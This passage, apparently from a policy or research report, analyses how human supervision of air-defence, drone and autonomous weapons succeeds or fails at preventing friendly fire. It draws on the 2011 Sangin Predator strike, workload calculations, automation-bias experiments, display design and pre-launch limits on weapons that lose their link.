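The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts go further than Hawley. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation in air defence have left many operators with only nominal control. The operators formally keep a decision or a veto, but they often lack the time, information or understanding of the system to question its output. Bode and Watts warn that as armed forces grow used to this arrangement, they may come to accept it as adequate human control over other weapons too.

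Hawley's experience supports much of this. American policy required "positive human control" over Patriot, but he says nobody clearly defined the phrase. In practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Defenders of human supervision can reply that Bode and Watts draw their evidence from accidents, where supervisors will mostly have failed. Crews may also have prevented many wrong shots, but when an operator rechecks a track, sees that it is an airliner and doesn't fire, there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry.

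The 2003 record doesn't show how well crews catch the system's mistakes. The coalition would have lost two aircraft if the system had wrongly selected 20 friendly aircraft and the crews had stopped it 18 times, or if it had wrongly selected only two and the crews had stopped neither. The crews would have caught 90 per cent of the mistakes in the first case and none in the second.

There is little published evidence of crews stopping a wrong shot. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls between Patriot and friendly aircraft in 1991, but does not say whether operators prevented the shots. The *Gettysburg* did not fire at the third jet it targeted. The crew may have prevented that shot, but people were already reporting friendly fire by then, so this is weak evidence that the crew would have caught the error unaided. The American gunner who recognised two scout vehicles by their hot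 wheels in 1991 is a clear case of a prevented shot, but he was aiming the weapon himself, not supervising a computer.

On this evidence, Bode and Watts are largely right about the Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust the system without question. Their argument fits the *Gettysburg* less well. The captain's supervision failed, but it was not a formality, because he had real authority and, according to the investigation, the people around him had enough time and information to correct him.

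Armed forces could measure how often operators stop a wrong shot if they kept the right records. Air defence systems can log each track that the computer recommends for engagement and each time an operator refuses or aborts. Investigators could then compare these records with flight data to establish what each track was. They would also need to count the enemies that operators wrongly spared, because an operator who refused every shot would save every friendly aircraft but leave the ship undefended.

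Operational tests could provide the same figures sooner, because the testers know which tracks are friendly. They could insert a false missile track or disable IFF without telling the crew, then count how often the crew stops the shot in time. Hawley reports mistakes in Patriot tests, which suggests that some of this information already exists, but he doesn't say how many errors crews caught.

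## What each operator interface lets a person see and stop

An *operator interface* consists of the displays, controls and data link through which a person sees what a weapon system's sensors detect and can command the system. It determines which mistakes the operator can notice and how late the operator can still correct them. Air defence crews judge aircraft mostly from radar symbols and IFF replies, while people who fly drones or direct ground robots usually work from video and maps.

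### Five interfaces compared

Suppose a friendly squad is lying in a field 200 metres from an enemy position, and someone is about to attack the squad by mistake. Whether that person notices the mistake depends partly on the interface. The entries below describe typical interfaces, and actual equipment varies.

| Interface | Sees the target and the ground around it | Sees friendly positions | Hears troops nearby | Can refuse | Can stop a weapon in flight | Delay |
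|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed cockpit | Both, by eye and camera, but often briefly and from far away | By eye, and sometimes on a map | Usually through a controller on the radio | Yes | Can steer some guided missiles away, but can't recall an unguided bomb | Almost none |
| Remote ground station | The target in detail, but little around it | On a map, if troops report them | By radio or text, often through other people | Yes | As in a cockpit, while the link works | One or two seconds by satellite |
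| First-person-view goggles | Whatever is in front of the drone | Seldom in the goggles, though a colleague may have a map | By radio, if somebody is listening | Yes | Yes, by steering the drone away while the link works | A fraction of a second |
| Tablet map | Symbols only | Yes, if troops report them | By radio, if on the same network | Only if the strike needs his approval | Seldom, so he must call whoever controls the weapon | Seconds to minutes, depending on the age of the reports |
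| One supervisor over several vehicles | One camera view at a time | On a map, if troops report them | Seldom, because each unit may use its own radio network | Only if the vehicles wait for his approval | Only if the weapon accepts an abort command and he notices in time | The link's delay plus the wait for his attention |

A remote operator often has to choose between seeing a target clearly and seeing what is around it. From 5 kilometres away, a camera zoomed in to a two-degree view covers a strip about 175 metres wide. If the picture is 1,280 pixels across, a man's shoulders are about four pixels wide. Zooming out to ten degrees covers 875 metres, enough to show both the squad and the enemy, but each man is less than one pixel wide. The operator can switch between the views but has to remember how they fit together.

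Delay matters most when something is moving. Suppose the video reaches a remote pilot one second late and his command takes another second to reach the aircraft. A vehicle driving at 10 metres per second will have moved 20 metres between when the camera recorded it and when the aircraft responds.

A pilot wearing goggles sees a much more recent picture but has little time to act on it. If his drone is flying at 30 metres per second and he can recognise a strip of coloured tape on a vehicle from 60 metres away, he has two seconds to turn the drone away. Hills or buildings may also block the radio signal as the drone descends, so he can lose the picture just when he is close enough to identify the target.

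A tablet user may see every friendly unit within 10 kilometres, but only as a symbol that somebody else has placed on the map. He can notice that a target is suspiciously close to a friendly icon, but without video he can't tell whether the men at the target are wearing friendly uniforms. Giving one person both the map and the video would help if he had time to compare them.

People on the ground may also distrust remote crews. Researchers who surveyed joint terminal attack controllers write in War on the Rocks that ground personnel voiced doubts about trusting unmanned aircraft in several combat scenarios. That doesn't show that remote crews make more mistakes, and the A-10 pilots who attacked British vehicles by mistake in 1991 and 2003 were directly overhead.

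### The Predator strike at Sangin

On 6 April 2011, a Predator drone killed Marine Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast near Sangin, in Afghanistan's Helmand province. *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* (Khan, 2011) calls these the first known friendly-fire deaths involving an unmanned aircraft. The most detailed public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, which draws on interviews and the military's 381-page investigation.

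About two dozen Marines under Lieutenant Christopher Huff were searching a road for bombs. Huff sent seven men, including Smith and Rast, to guard a position about 50 yards to the west. Walls blocked their way, so they went farther. Insurgents fired on them, and they lay down in a poppy field and shot back toward buildings to the west.

The people involved in the strike each had part of the picture:

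| Who | What they saw or heard | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot in Nevada | Three figures and muzzle flashes, which he took for insurgents firing on the Marines | That an analyst had doubts |
| Analyst in Indiana | The same flashes, pointing west, away from the Marines on the road | That a strike was imminent |
| Intelligence coordinator and trainee in California | The same flashes, which they thought pointed east, towards the Marines | That the analyst was right about the direction |
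| Marine officers at a base 12 miles away | The video, the pilot's reports and Huff's reports | That some of Huff's men were more than 200 yards from the road |
| Huff, with the platoon | Inaccurate position reports from two sergeants | Where all his men were |
| The squad in the field | Gunfire from the west | That the drone crew was watching them |

The Marine officers asked for air support after the first report of gunfire at 8:20 a.m., and the Predator arrived within seven minutes. At 8:41 the pilot reported muzzle flashes. Thirty-one seconds later the officers ordered him to prepare to fire if someone could confirm that the shooters were hostile. They authorised the strike at 8:49.

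The analyst had first typed that three friendlies were in view, and then that they were shooting west. Almost immediately he withdrew the first message and wrote that he was "unable to discern who pers are" (persons). He remained certain that they were shooting west. That should have been enough to make the pilot look again, because insurgents attacking the Marines on the road would have been shooting east.

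The analyst could pass his doubt to the pilot only through the coordinator's team in California. The team disagreed with him about the direction, so the trainee asked him to check again and did not relay his message. The analyst and the team were still debating the direction by text when the pilot fired. The analyst couldn't hear the radio traffic, so he didn't know how little time was left.

The Marine battalion had also recently changed its rules to speed up Predator strikes and keep analysts' comments from delaying missions. The analysts said they were trained not to intervene when US troops were in danger unless they saw women or children, or evidence of a possible war crime. The investigation found that they should have pressed their concerns harder, but the rules gave them good reason not to.

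The ground troops had a last chance to stop the strike. The officers had told Huff that the target was near "Building 58", a number on a military map. A sergeant in the squad told a corporal to look it up only after hearing the order to fire. The corporal found that the building was behind them, not where they thought the Taliban were. By then the squad had heard that the missile would hit in 17 seconds.

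Even a perfect abort control would probably not have helped at that point. The correction would have had to go from the squad to Huff, then to the base, then to the pilot. At five seconds a call, those three calls would have taken 15 of the 17 seconds, and the corporal had already used some of the 17. But the eight minutes between the order to prepare and the order to fire were ample time to look up a building.

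The investigation put much of the blame on Huff for losing track of his men, and said he could have called off the strike at any time before the pilot fired. He could have, but he had no reason to while he believed that all his men were on or near the road. A position tracker with the squad might have shown him that some were not.

A better camera might not have prevented the mistake. An early report, the Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. troops killed by ‘friendly fire’ in Afghanistan* (2011), noted that drone video is sometimes blurry and hard to interpret. It quoted an official who said the Marines had seen unknown men heading towards them, whereas the later account says the men were lying in a field. The pilot at first wondered whether the blobs on his screen were animals. But when he replayed the video, he could see that the flashes pointed away from the road, and he could not understand how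 he had seen the opposite. The people who could have pointed this out had no quick way to reach him.

Passing every doubt to the pilot would also be risky, because analysts may be wrong and troops under fire can die while a crew discusses a comment. A senior officer told the newspaper that the quick decision was understandable for this reason, although Huff thought that insurgent fire had mostly died down. It could work better to let the coordinator handle most comments himself but require him to tell the pilot at once about any disagreement over who was shooting at whom.

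### One supervisor and many vehicles

At Sangin, several people watched one aircraft. Armed forces would like one person to supervise several vehicles instead, because that requires fewer staff, but it quickly exhausts the supervisor's attention.

Suppose each vehicle asks the supervisor for a decision every five minutes, on average, and he needs 20 seconds to look at the picture, check the map and answer. With *n* vehicles, the share of his time that decisions take up is

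*u* = 20*n* / 300 = *n* / 15.

Ten vehicles therefore take up 67 per cent of his time, and fifteen take up all of it. He will fall behind well before that, because two vehicles will sometimes ask at once. If requests arrive at random and he answers them in order, the average wait before he starts on a request is

20*u* / (2(1 − *u*)) seconds.

| Vehicles | Share of his time taken up | Average wait |
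|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | 140 seconds |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Adding two vehicles to a group of ten doubles the average wait, and adding another two more than triples it. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers a kilometre in 40 seconds, so the picture that prompted its request may no longer be useful.

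Combat is likely to be worse than this because requests tend to arrive together. If five vehicles see the same enemy column, they may all ask at once, and the last will wait 80 seconds before the supervisor looks at its request. He also has to work out where each vehicle is and what it has been doing. If this adds ten seconds to each decision, ten vehicles are enough to take up all his time.

A supervisor who is falling behind can keep up by deciding faster. With 20 vehicles, he has to spend less than 15 seconds on each request, and the easiest step to skip is comparing the camera's picture with friendly positions. He may end up approving whatever the software proposes, which is what Hawley feared poorly trained Patriot crews would do.

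As in air defence, delay is most dangerous to friendly troops when the weapon can fire without approval. If a vehicle fires unless its supervisor objects within 15 seconds, the supervisor can't finish even one 20-second check before it fires.

Adding a second supervisor, so that each person takes five vehicles, cuts the average wait from 20 seconds to 5. A planner should therefore base the number of vehicles per supervisor on the busiest few minutes of a battle. An average over a quiet day would greatly overstate how many vehicles one person can supervise when they all find targets.

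### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones

Air forces are testing armed uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters, which raises the question of who authorises their shots. In October 2025, the pilot of an American F-22 directed an uncrewed MQ-20 from a tablet in his cockpit, so he had two of the interfaces in the table at once while flying his own aircraft.

In an Australian test in December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. An operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, authorised the shot. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, a crewed F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and the three aircraft shared the data.

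An operator in a radar aircraft isn't manoeuvring a fighter, sees a much wider area and may know about friendly flights that the fighter crew doesn't know about. But he sees the target as a symbol, while the fighter crew may be close enough to identify it by eye, so both need a way to veto the shot. In 1994 the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had been in contact with the two Black Hawks, yet nobody aboard stopped the F-15 pilots from shooting them down. Letting both crews veto a shot helps only if each knows that it is responsible for objecting.

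Under either arrangement, even a few decisions can overload a person. Two uncrewed aircraft that each need 20 seconds of a pilot's attention every five minutes take up only 13 per cent of his time. But they are most likely to need a decision during a fight, when he may not be able to look away from his own target for even five seconds.

The Australian test shows that data and permission can pass between the aircraft quickly enough for a successful shot. It provides little evidence about friendly fire, because a test range has few unexpected aircraft. A stricter test would add friendly aircraft with faulty transponders, interrupt the link between the crews, and count how often someone refuses a shot at a friendly aircraft. Planners would also have to decide what the uncrewed aircraft should do if it loses the link before permission arrives.

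### How often people follow wrong advice

Experimenters can plant mistakes in a machine's output and count how often people accept them, a rate that accident records can't show. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias* and unjustified rejection of its advice *algorithm aversion*.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in ten pictures with partly or fully hidden features, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

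People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The pattern is plausible, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The participants also had little reason to trust their own answers and little to lose by taking advice. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance.

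Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

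These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates account for differences in accuracy during practice, when cadets got 77 per cent right and civilians 52 per cent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That would be a serious problem for an identification aid, but the figure seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change his answer. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with advice in total. The analysis contains 516, which is close to that total. If agreements were counted as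 rejections, the true rate of distrust is much lower.

The cadets' advantage over the civilians is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots were widely used. Cadets may also differ from career soldiers, who have more experience but might have been taught less about AI.

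A different experiment found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight pictures of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds per picture. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times.

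The robot's opinion was random, though the participants didn't know that. In a first experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed with them. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment with 423 people, they reversed it 67.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

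Part of this deference was reasonable given what the participants believed. Suppose a person is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the person should expect the robot to be right in about 61 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.28 compared with 0.2 × 0.72) and therefore follow it. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was good at the task. It had told them that it could make mistakes, and they had no evidence of its accuracy because nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. In the second experiment, they still rated it as more capable than themselves.

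The task probably made deference more likely, because participants had to remember a symbol that had already vanished. In the aircraft task, participants could compare the picture with a guide. This may partly explain why so few cadets followed wrong advice, and it suggests that operators are safer if they can check the machine's advice against something on their own screens.

People may also sound more sceptical than they are. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none said they had followed it blindly. This is compatible with the findings of Holbrook and colleagues, since a person may distrust a machine's ethics and still trust its visual identifications. But the study relies on participants' written accounts of their decisions, and few people would describe themselves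 as blindly obedient.

### What the laboratory leaves out

None of the participants risked dying or killing a comrade. Real danger might make operators check more carefully, or it might make them accept the first answer. Participants in Holbrook's experiments were less willing to reverse their decision when they had identified people as civilians than when they had identified them as enemies, so they seem to have taken the task seriously. But the researchers say the task wasn't particularly stressful and didn't resemble real targeting procedures.

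The mix of friends and enemies is also unrealistic. Half the symbols in Holbrook's task marked enemies, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. An operator who has seen 500 correct "friendly" labels may get bored and stop checking them, which ten or twelve trials can't reproduce. These experiments also can't measure what happens when a machine gives no warning. In the aircraft studies, participants who received no recommendation in a round had no chance to change their answer, and in Holbrook's experiments the robot always gave an assessment.

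The participants also worked alone. They couldn't call a neighbouring unit or ask a patrol to switch on a light, and nobody outranked them. At Sangin the pilot and the analyst looked at the same video and reached different conclusions, and the result depended on how the people between them handled the disagreement. An experiment that tests one person with one screen can't show how people handle such a disagreement.

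A figure such as 8.3 per cent therefore shouldn't go straight into a calculation of combat risk. The experiments are more useful for comparing displays, because the artificial conditions affect both versions. If one display halves the number of wrong answers in the laboratory, it is worth testing in the field, even though the improvement in combat may be smaller.

### Displays that helped

Some of the best evidence supports showing operators how reliable an aid is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), the Canadian researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands simulated a system in which a soldier's rifle sends a coded signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft IFF, the lack of a reply doesn't prove that the target is hostile. The study had 24 people use the aid at different levels of reliability and told half of them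 how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

How the warning was displayed also mattered. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments from the same Canadian programme. In the third, researchers showed the aid's reliability as a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, and participants became better at telling targets apart. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together than when they appeared in separate places, where a soldier may miss the warning.

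Displayed confidence is useful only if it is accurate. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people an imperfect target-detection aid and varied both its stated confidence (25, 50 or 75 per cent) and whether it was an "expert" or a "novice". People were more willing to follow an "expert" aid that stated high confidence. Operators are therefore more likely to follow a wrong identification if the software overstates its confidence. The display should also make clear whether the confidence figure refers to the vehicle's model or to the side it belongs to.

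Small differences in an interface's wording may affect how much people trust it. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment on labelling targets, participants distrusted a software agent most when it reported what it *thought* a target was, and less when it reported that it had *marked* the target. The agent didn't explain its choice in either case. The researchers suggest that the tentative wording may have prompted people to ask why. If so, a designer who tries only to reduce distrust could remove wording that prompts people to check the agent's choice.

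The case for showing the age of data is strong in principle, but none of these experiments tested it. A friendly patrol's icon could fade as its last report gets older, like the degrading graphic in the Canadian study. The display could also draw a circle around the icon that grows at the patrol's walking speed, so the operator doesn't have to calculate where the patrol might be. Researchers could test these designs by moving a simulated patrol after its last report and counting how many operators fire at its new position with each version of the map.

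Asking for the operator's view before revealing the machine's answer isn't enough to prevent overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues did this, and people still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The researchers suggest stronger measures, such as requiring a period of deliberation before showing the advice, or giving advice only when the operator asks for it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals, but it is unknown whether they would work for an operator with ten seconds to decide.

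The operator's first answer could be more useful if the system kept it. Suppose 100 friendly and 100 enemy vehicles appear. The operator misjudges 20 of each and the machine misjudges 10 of each, independently. If the operator adopts the machine's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements, he will fire at 14 friends and 86 enemies. If he may fire only when his first answer and the machine's were both "hostile", he will fire at 2 friends and 72 enemies. The second rule spares 12 more friendly vehicles but leaves 14 more enemies for a further check, which may be worthwhile only when there is time for that check.

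An interface also has to let people act on what they notice. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis on teams of Marines and robots, Fout and Ploski (2018) propose that a robot should be observable, predictable and directable, so that a Marine can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change what it does. This is a design proposal rather than a test result, but designers can measure each of these properties. To test whether a weapon is directable, they should measure the time from when a soldier on the ground recognises a mistake to when the weapon turns away. Starting the measurement when an operator presses "abort" would leave out the time taken by the radio calls needed to reach the operator.

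## Weapons that select targets without contact with an operator

Nobody can turn away a weapon whose link has failed, even if a soldier on the ground quickly recognises the mistake. Jamming, hills or distance may break the link, and sometimes a force gives it up on purpose. The US Navy officer McGeehan points out in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1* that a force that limits its own transmissions to stay hidden may get little or no feedback from an autonomous vehicle, even one that is supposed to report. People can then control the weapon only through decisions they made before launch.

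### A chosen target and a searched area

The danger to friendly troops depends heavily on whether a person has already chosen the target. Suppose a drone pilot marks what he identifies as an enemy tank 400 metres away, and jamming cuts his video feed as the drone begins its dive. At 25 metres per second, the drone hits the tank 16 seconds later. The pilot can't stop it, but he has seen the target. Friendly troops are in danger only if he misidentified the tank, if they are close to it, or if the software switches to another vehicle.

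Now suppose someone sends a drone to search 16 square kilometres for half an hour and attack any tank it finds. Nobody has seen the target, which may not have arrived yet. The drone could attack any friendly tank that enters the area, and it flies without operator control for more than 100 times as long.

The definition of an autonomous weapon in the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026) covers a drone that searches for targets, but not one that merely locks on to a target chosen beforehand. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) compares a weapon that keeps to a chosen target with an arrow that corrects its own flight. The archer no longer controls the arrow, but it still follows the archer's intent.

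Devitt classes loitering munitions, which circle before they attack, as weapons that keep to a target a human selected. The ICRC counts some of them as autonomous, so a weapon's name doesn't show which kind it is. A drone can also change from one kind to the other in flight. If smoke hides the tank a human marked and the software looks for the nearest similar vehicle, the software is choosing the target. A safer rule would have the drone break off its attack when it loses the lock.

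### What forces are using

Besides loitering munitions and ships' close-in guns, the ICRC's examples of autonomous weapons already in use include mines, sensor-fused munitions (which use sensors to find a target) and active protection systems, which defend vehicles against incoming projectiles. Forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out. A person supervises almost all of the weapons in real time, and many stay in one place.

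Mines are the main exception to this supervision. A friendly lorry can set off a mine just as an enemy one can, so armies protect their own troops by recording where the mines are and marking safe lanes. Armies exercise all this control in advance, and it protects only soldiers who know about the minefield and stay out of it.

The ICRC warns that the limits on where and against what forces use autonomous weapons are loosening, while drone swarms and artificial intelligence add to the pressure on those limits. In the better-known use of autonomy in Ukraine, a pilot marks a target and software finishes the attack despite jamming. Makers also advertise drones that find targets unaided, but outsiders can seldom confirm such claims, because a video of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether a pilot or the software chose the lorry. They would need the drone's logs, its orders and a record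 of whether its link was working. Neither makers nor armed forces appear to have published such records for combat in Ukraine, so it remains uncertain how often drones there choose their own targets.

### What people can fix before launch

A person supervising a weapon can limit it before launch and react to events afterwards. The table shows how much of each form of control remains when the weapon has no link to an operator.

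| Human control | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Reproduced | The weapon can compare its position and aim point with a stored boundary, as long as its navigation works |
| Time limit | Reproduced | A clock needs no link |
| Number of engagements | Reproduced | The weapon can count its own attacks |
| Target type | Partly reproduced | Software may recognise a model of vehicle without showing which side is using it |
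| Conditions for breaking off | Partly reproduced | The weapon can respond only to conditions that somebody listed and its sensors can detect |
| Reacting to friends who move after launch | Not reproduced | Stored positions stay as they were at launch |
| Reacting to a cue nobody foresaw | Not reproduced | No stored rule covers it |
| Hearing a third party's warning | Not reproduced | The warning can't reach the weapon |
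| Following a change of orders | Not reproduced | The old order stays in force until it expires |

Limiting the number of engagements reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't make the first mistake less likely. If software misidentifies four friendly tanks as enemy tanks, a weapon that may attack only once destroys at most one. But ten such weapons could still make ten attacks if they have no link between them, because they can't share a count.

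Conditions for breaking off an attack work best when they concern the weapon itself, such as low fuel or lost navigation, but they can also cover missing evidence. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera alone may not be enough, and the drone may have to withdraw. This rule is sensible for a drone that loses its link unexpectedly, but a drone meant to work without a link could never meet it, so its planners would have to accept weaker evidence from the start.

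Planners also need to decide where the weapon goes after breaking off, and to tell the troops there. In January 2026, a Ukrainian crew shot down a Switchblade munition that had reportedly lost its link and gone back to circle near Ukrainian positions.

Movement after launch is harder to deal with. Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a person knows something only if he would not have believed it had it been false. Staff who check an area just before launch may have good reason to call it clear, but the weapon will still have it recorded as clear if a friendly platoon drives in a minute later. Even if the area stays clear, the record is right only by luck.

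A weapon can get some newer information without contacting its operator. It could send a coded challenge to nearby vehicles and break off its attack if one gives a friendly reply. This would help most with vehicles that carry working transponders, which soldiers on foot and allied units may not have. Jamming that cuts the link to the operator might also block the replies.

A weapon that receives no messages would also miss some of the signs that pilots noticed in past attacks. In Uruzgan in 2010, according to CNA, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, because Afghan women often wear such clothes. Near Basra in 2003, the A-10 pilots who had attacked British vehicles saw red smoke, a signal to cease fire, and then heard from the British unit by radio. Designers could program a weapon to look for red smoke, since forces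 agree on that signal beforehand, but before Uruzgan they would probably not have thought of bright clothing. The weapon also couldn't receive a radio call like the one from the British unit.

McGeehan takes his example of an unforeseen situation from the stock market in 2010, when trading programs following preset criteria misread what was happening and briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in market value. He suggests that a military system could fail in the same way. He acknowledges that people also misread situations, but a person may still change his mind when someone shouts at him.

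### A friendly platoon at minute 12

Suppose a drone with one warhead is searching the 16 square kilometres for enemy tanks, and will stop after 30 minutes. No friendly troops are in the area at launch. Then a platoon of four friendly tanks finds a bridge down, takes another road and enters the area at minute 12. Both sides use the same model of tank. The platoon reports its position, and headquarters notices the danger at minute 13.

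| | Live link | Contact every ten minutes | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| At minute 10 | The area is clear, so the search goes on | Headquarters finds the area clear and extends permission to minute 20 | The drone keeps searching |
| At minute 13 | Headquarters orders the drone to stop | Headquarters has to wait for the next contact | Headquarters can't send an order |
| Drone stops searching | Minute 13.5 | Minute 20 | Minute 30 |
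| Platoon in danger for | 1.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Chance of an attack on the platoon | 7% | 33% | 59% |

The last row assumes that the drone would find and attack a friendly tank once every 20 minutes on average. The chance of an attack within *t* minutes is then

1 − e^(−*t*/20).

The rate is invented, and the chance would be lower if the drone might use its warhead on an enemy first. But the comparison shows that the chance depends heavily on how long the drone keeps searching after the platoon arrives.

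The drone is in contact with headquarters every ten minutes. Headquarters answered correctly at minute 10, but its answer was out of date two minutes later. If friendly troops enter the search area at a random moment, the next contact is five minutes away on average. Having the drone's permission expire doesn't shorten this wait, but it helps if jamming blocks the contact at minute 20, because the drone then stops instead of searching for another ten minutes.

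An unreliable link may also work briefly at minute 15, so headquarters should keep trying to reach the drone. If headquarters sends an order to stop and receives no acknowledgement, it should treat the drone as still searching, since jamming may have blocked either the order or the reply.

Planners can get a similar result without a link by using shorter searches. Instead of sending one drone for 30 minutes, they could send three in turn for ten minutes each and check the area before each one starts. They would cancel the third after learning about the platoon, so the danger would end at minute 20, as it would with contact every ten minutes. This takes more drones, and each check has to cover the drone's flight to the area as well as its search.

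Headquarters may also be able to reach the platoon when it can't reach the drone. At 30 kilometres an hour, the platoon is 500 metres inside the area at minute 13. If it turns round immediately, it gets out at minute 14, and the chance of an attack is about 10 per cent instead of 59, almost as low as with a live link to the drone.

This remedy works only if the platoon's radio works and the person who hears from the platoon knows about the search. The same jamming could block both links. Ideally, the platoon would already have the search area on its map and stay out, but it might have no other safe road. Either way, planners should tell neighbouring units when and where an uncontrolled weapon will be searching, much as engineers tell them about a minefield.

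### Mission orders that software can check

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on putting such limits into a robot's orders. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method they developed with the weapons maker Raytheon, which paid for the study.

Planners first divide a mission into phases, such as launch, search and return. Each phase can end in success, failure or an exception, such as a breach of a constraint. The robot might start the next phase after a success, begin a recovery procedure after a failure, and wait for further instructions after an exception. The order can include safe zones, periods when the robot has permission to act, and points at which a person must approve the next step.

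The planners then write the order in a structured language that people and computers can both read. Software checks it for contradictions and missing requirements, and a simulation shows how the mission would run. If each phase has three possible results and no phase repeats, a mission of eight phases has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A computer can check all of them, whereas nobody could list every situation that might arise on a battlefield.

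Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval missions:

- **Sailor overboard:** a robot near the ship helps to find and track the sailor.
- **Lifeboat:** a robot far from the ship finds a lifeboat and stays with it.
- **Pirates:** robots protect a merchant ship, first with warnings and then, if a person orders it, with lethal force.
- **Hospital ship:** an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals.

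In one version of the hospital ship mission, a robot swarm reacts to the signals immediately and attacks a protected ship. In the other, the robots compare the signals with other evidence, a person has to confirm the identification, and lethal force needs authorisation. The robots don't attack, but report the threat and search for whoever is responsible.

*Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School project page, describes the aim as confidence that robots will do what people tell them to do and won't do what people forbid. The logical checks are an advantage here because they could catch an order that opens a zone in one line and closes it in another before a robot has to deal with the contradiction.

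Logical checks don't show whether the facts in an order are still true. An order to attack tanks in a clear area for 30 minutes could pass every check, and the drone would still endanger the platoon at minute 12. Brutzman and colleagues list a possible hazard to friendly forces as one reason to end a task, but they left writing all such stopping conditions precisely into the mission language to future work. The robot would also need some way to detect the hazard.

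The tests were also limited to logic tools and simulations. The school had earlier run two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, at sea. Phoenix used reasoning modelled on a submarine commander's, which the researchers found they couldn't generally prove correct. Aries used simpler logic, and they could check every possible outcome of its missions. Neither vehicle carried the later ethical constraints, so the sea trials support the basic method of checking missions but don't show that it protects friendly forces.

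Both armed missions require human authorisation before lethal force. That requirement provides much of the protection in the hospital ship case, but it would leave a robot with no link unable to attack. Brutzman and colleagues also allow people to give authorisation in advance and store it in the robot. A robot with no link could then attack, but this brings back the problem of the platoon, because the person authorising the attack can't know what will be in the area when it happens.

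They conclude that human control is possible at long range and through jamming if orders are well defined and messages are secure. This seems too strong for friendly fire, because secure messages can't deliver an order that jamming has blocked. They can let a robot verify that an order is genuine and help it detect that an earlier one is missing, which would be useful over an intermittent link.

### Advance control directives

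*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, a broader document that would set out what an autonomous system may do while out of contact. The name is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The commander who signs the advance control directive would take responsibility for what the system does under it.

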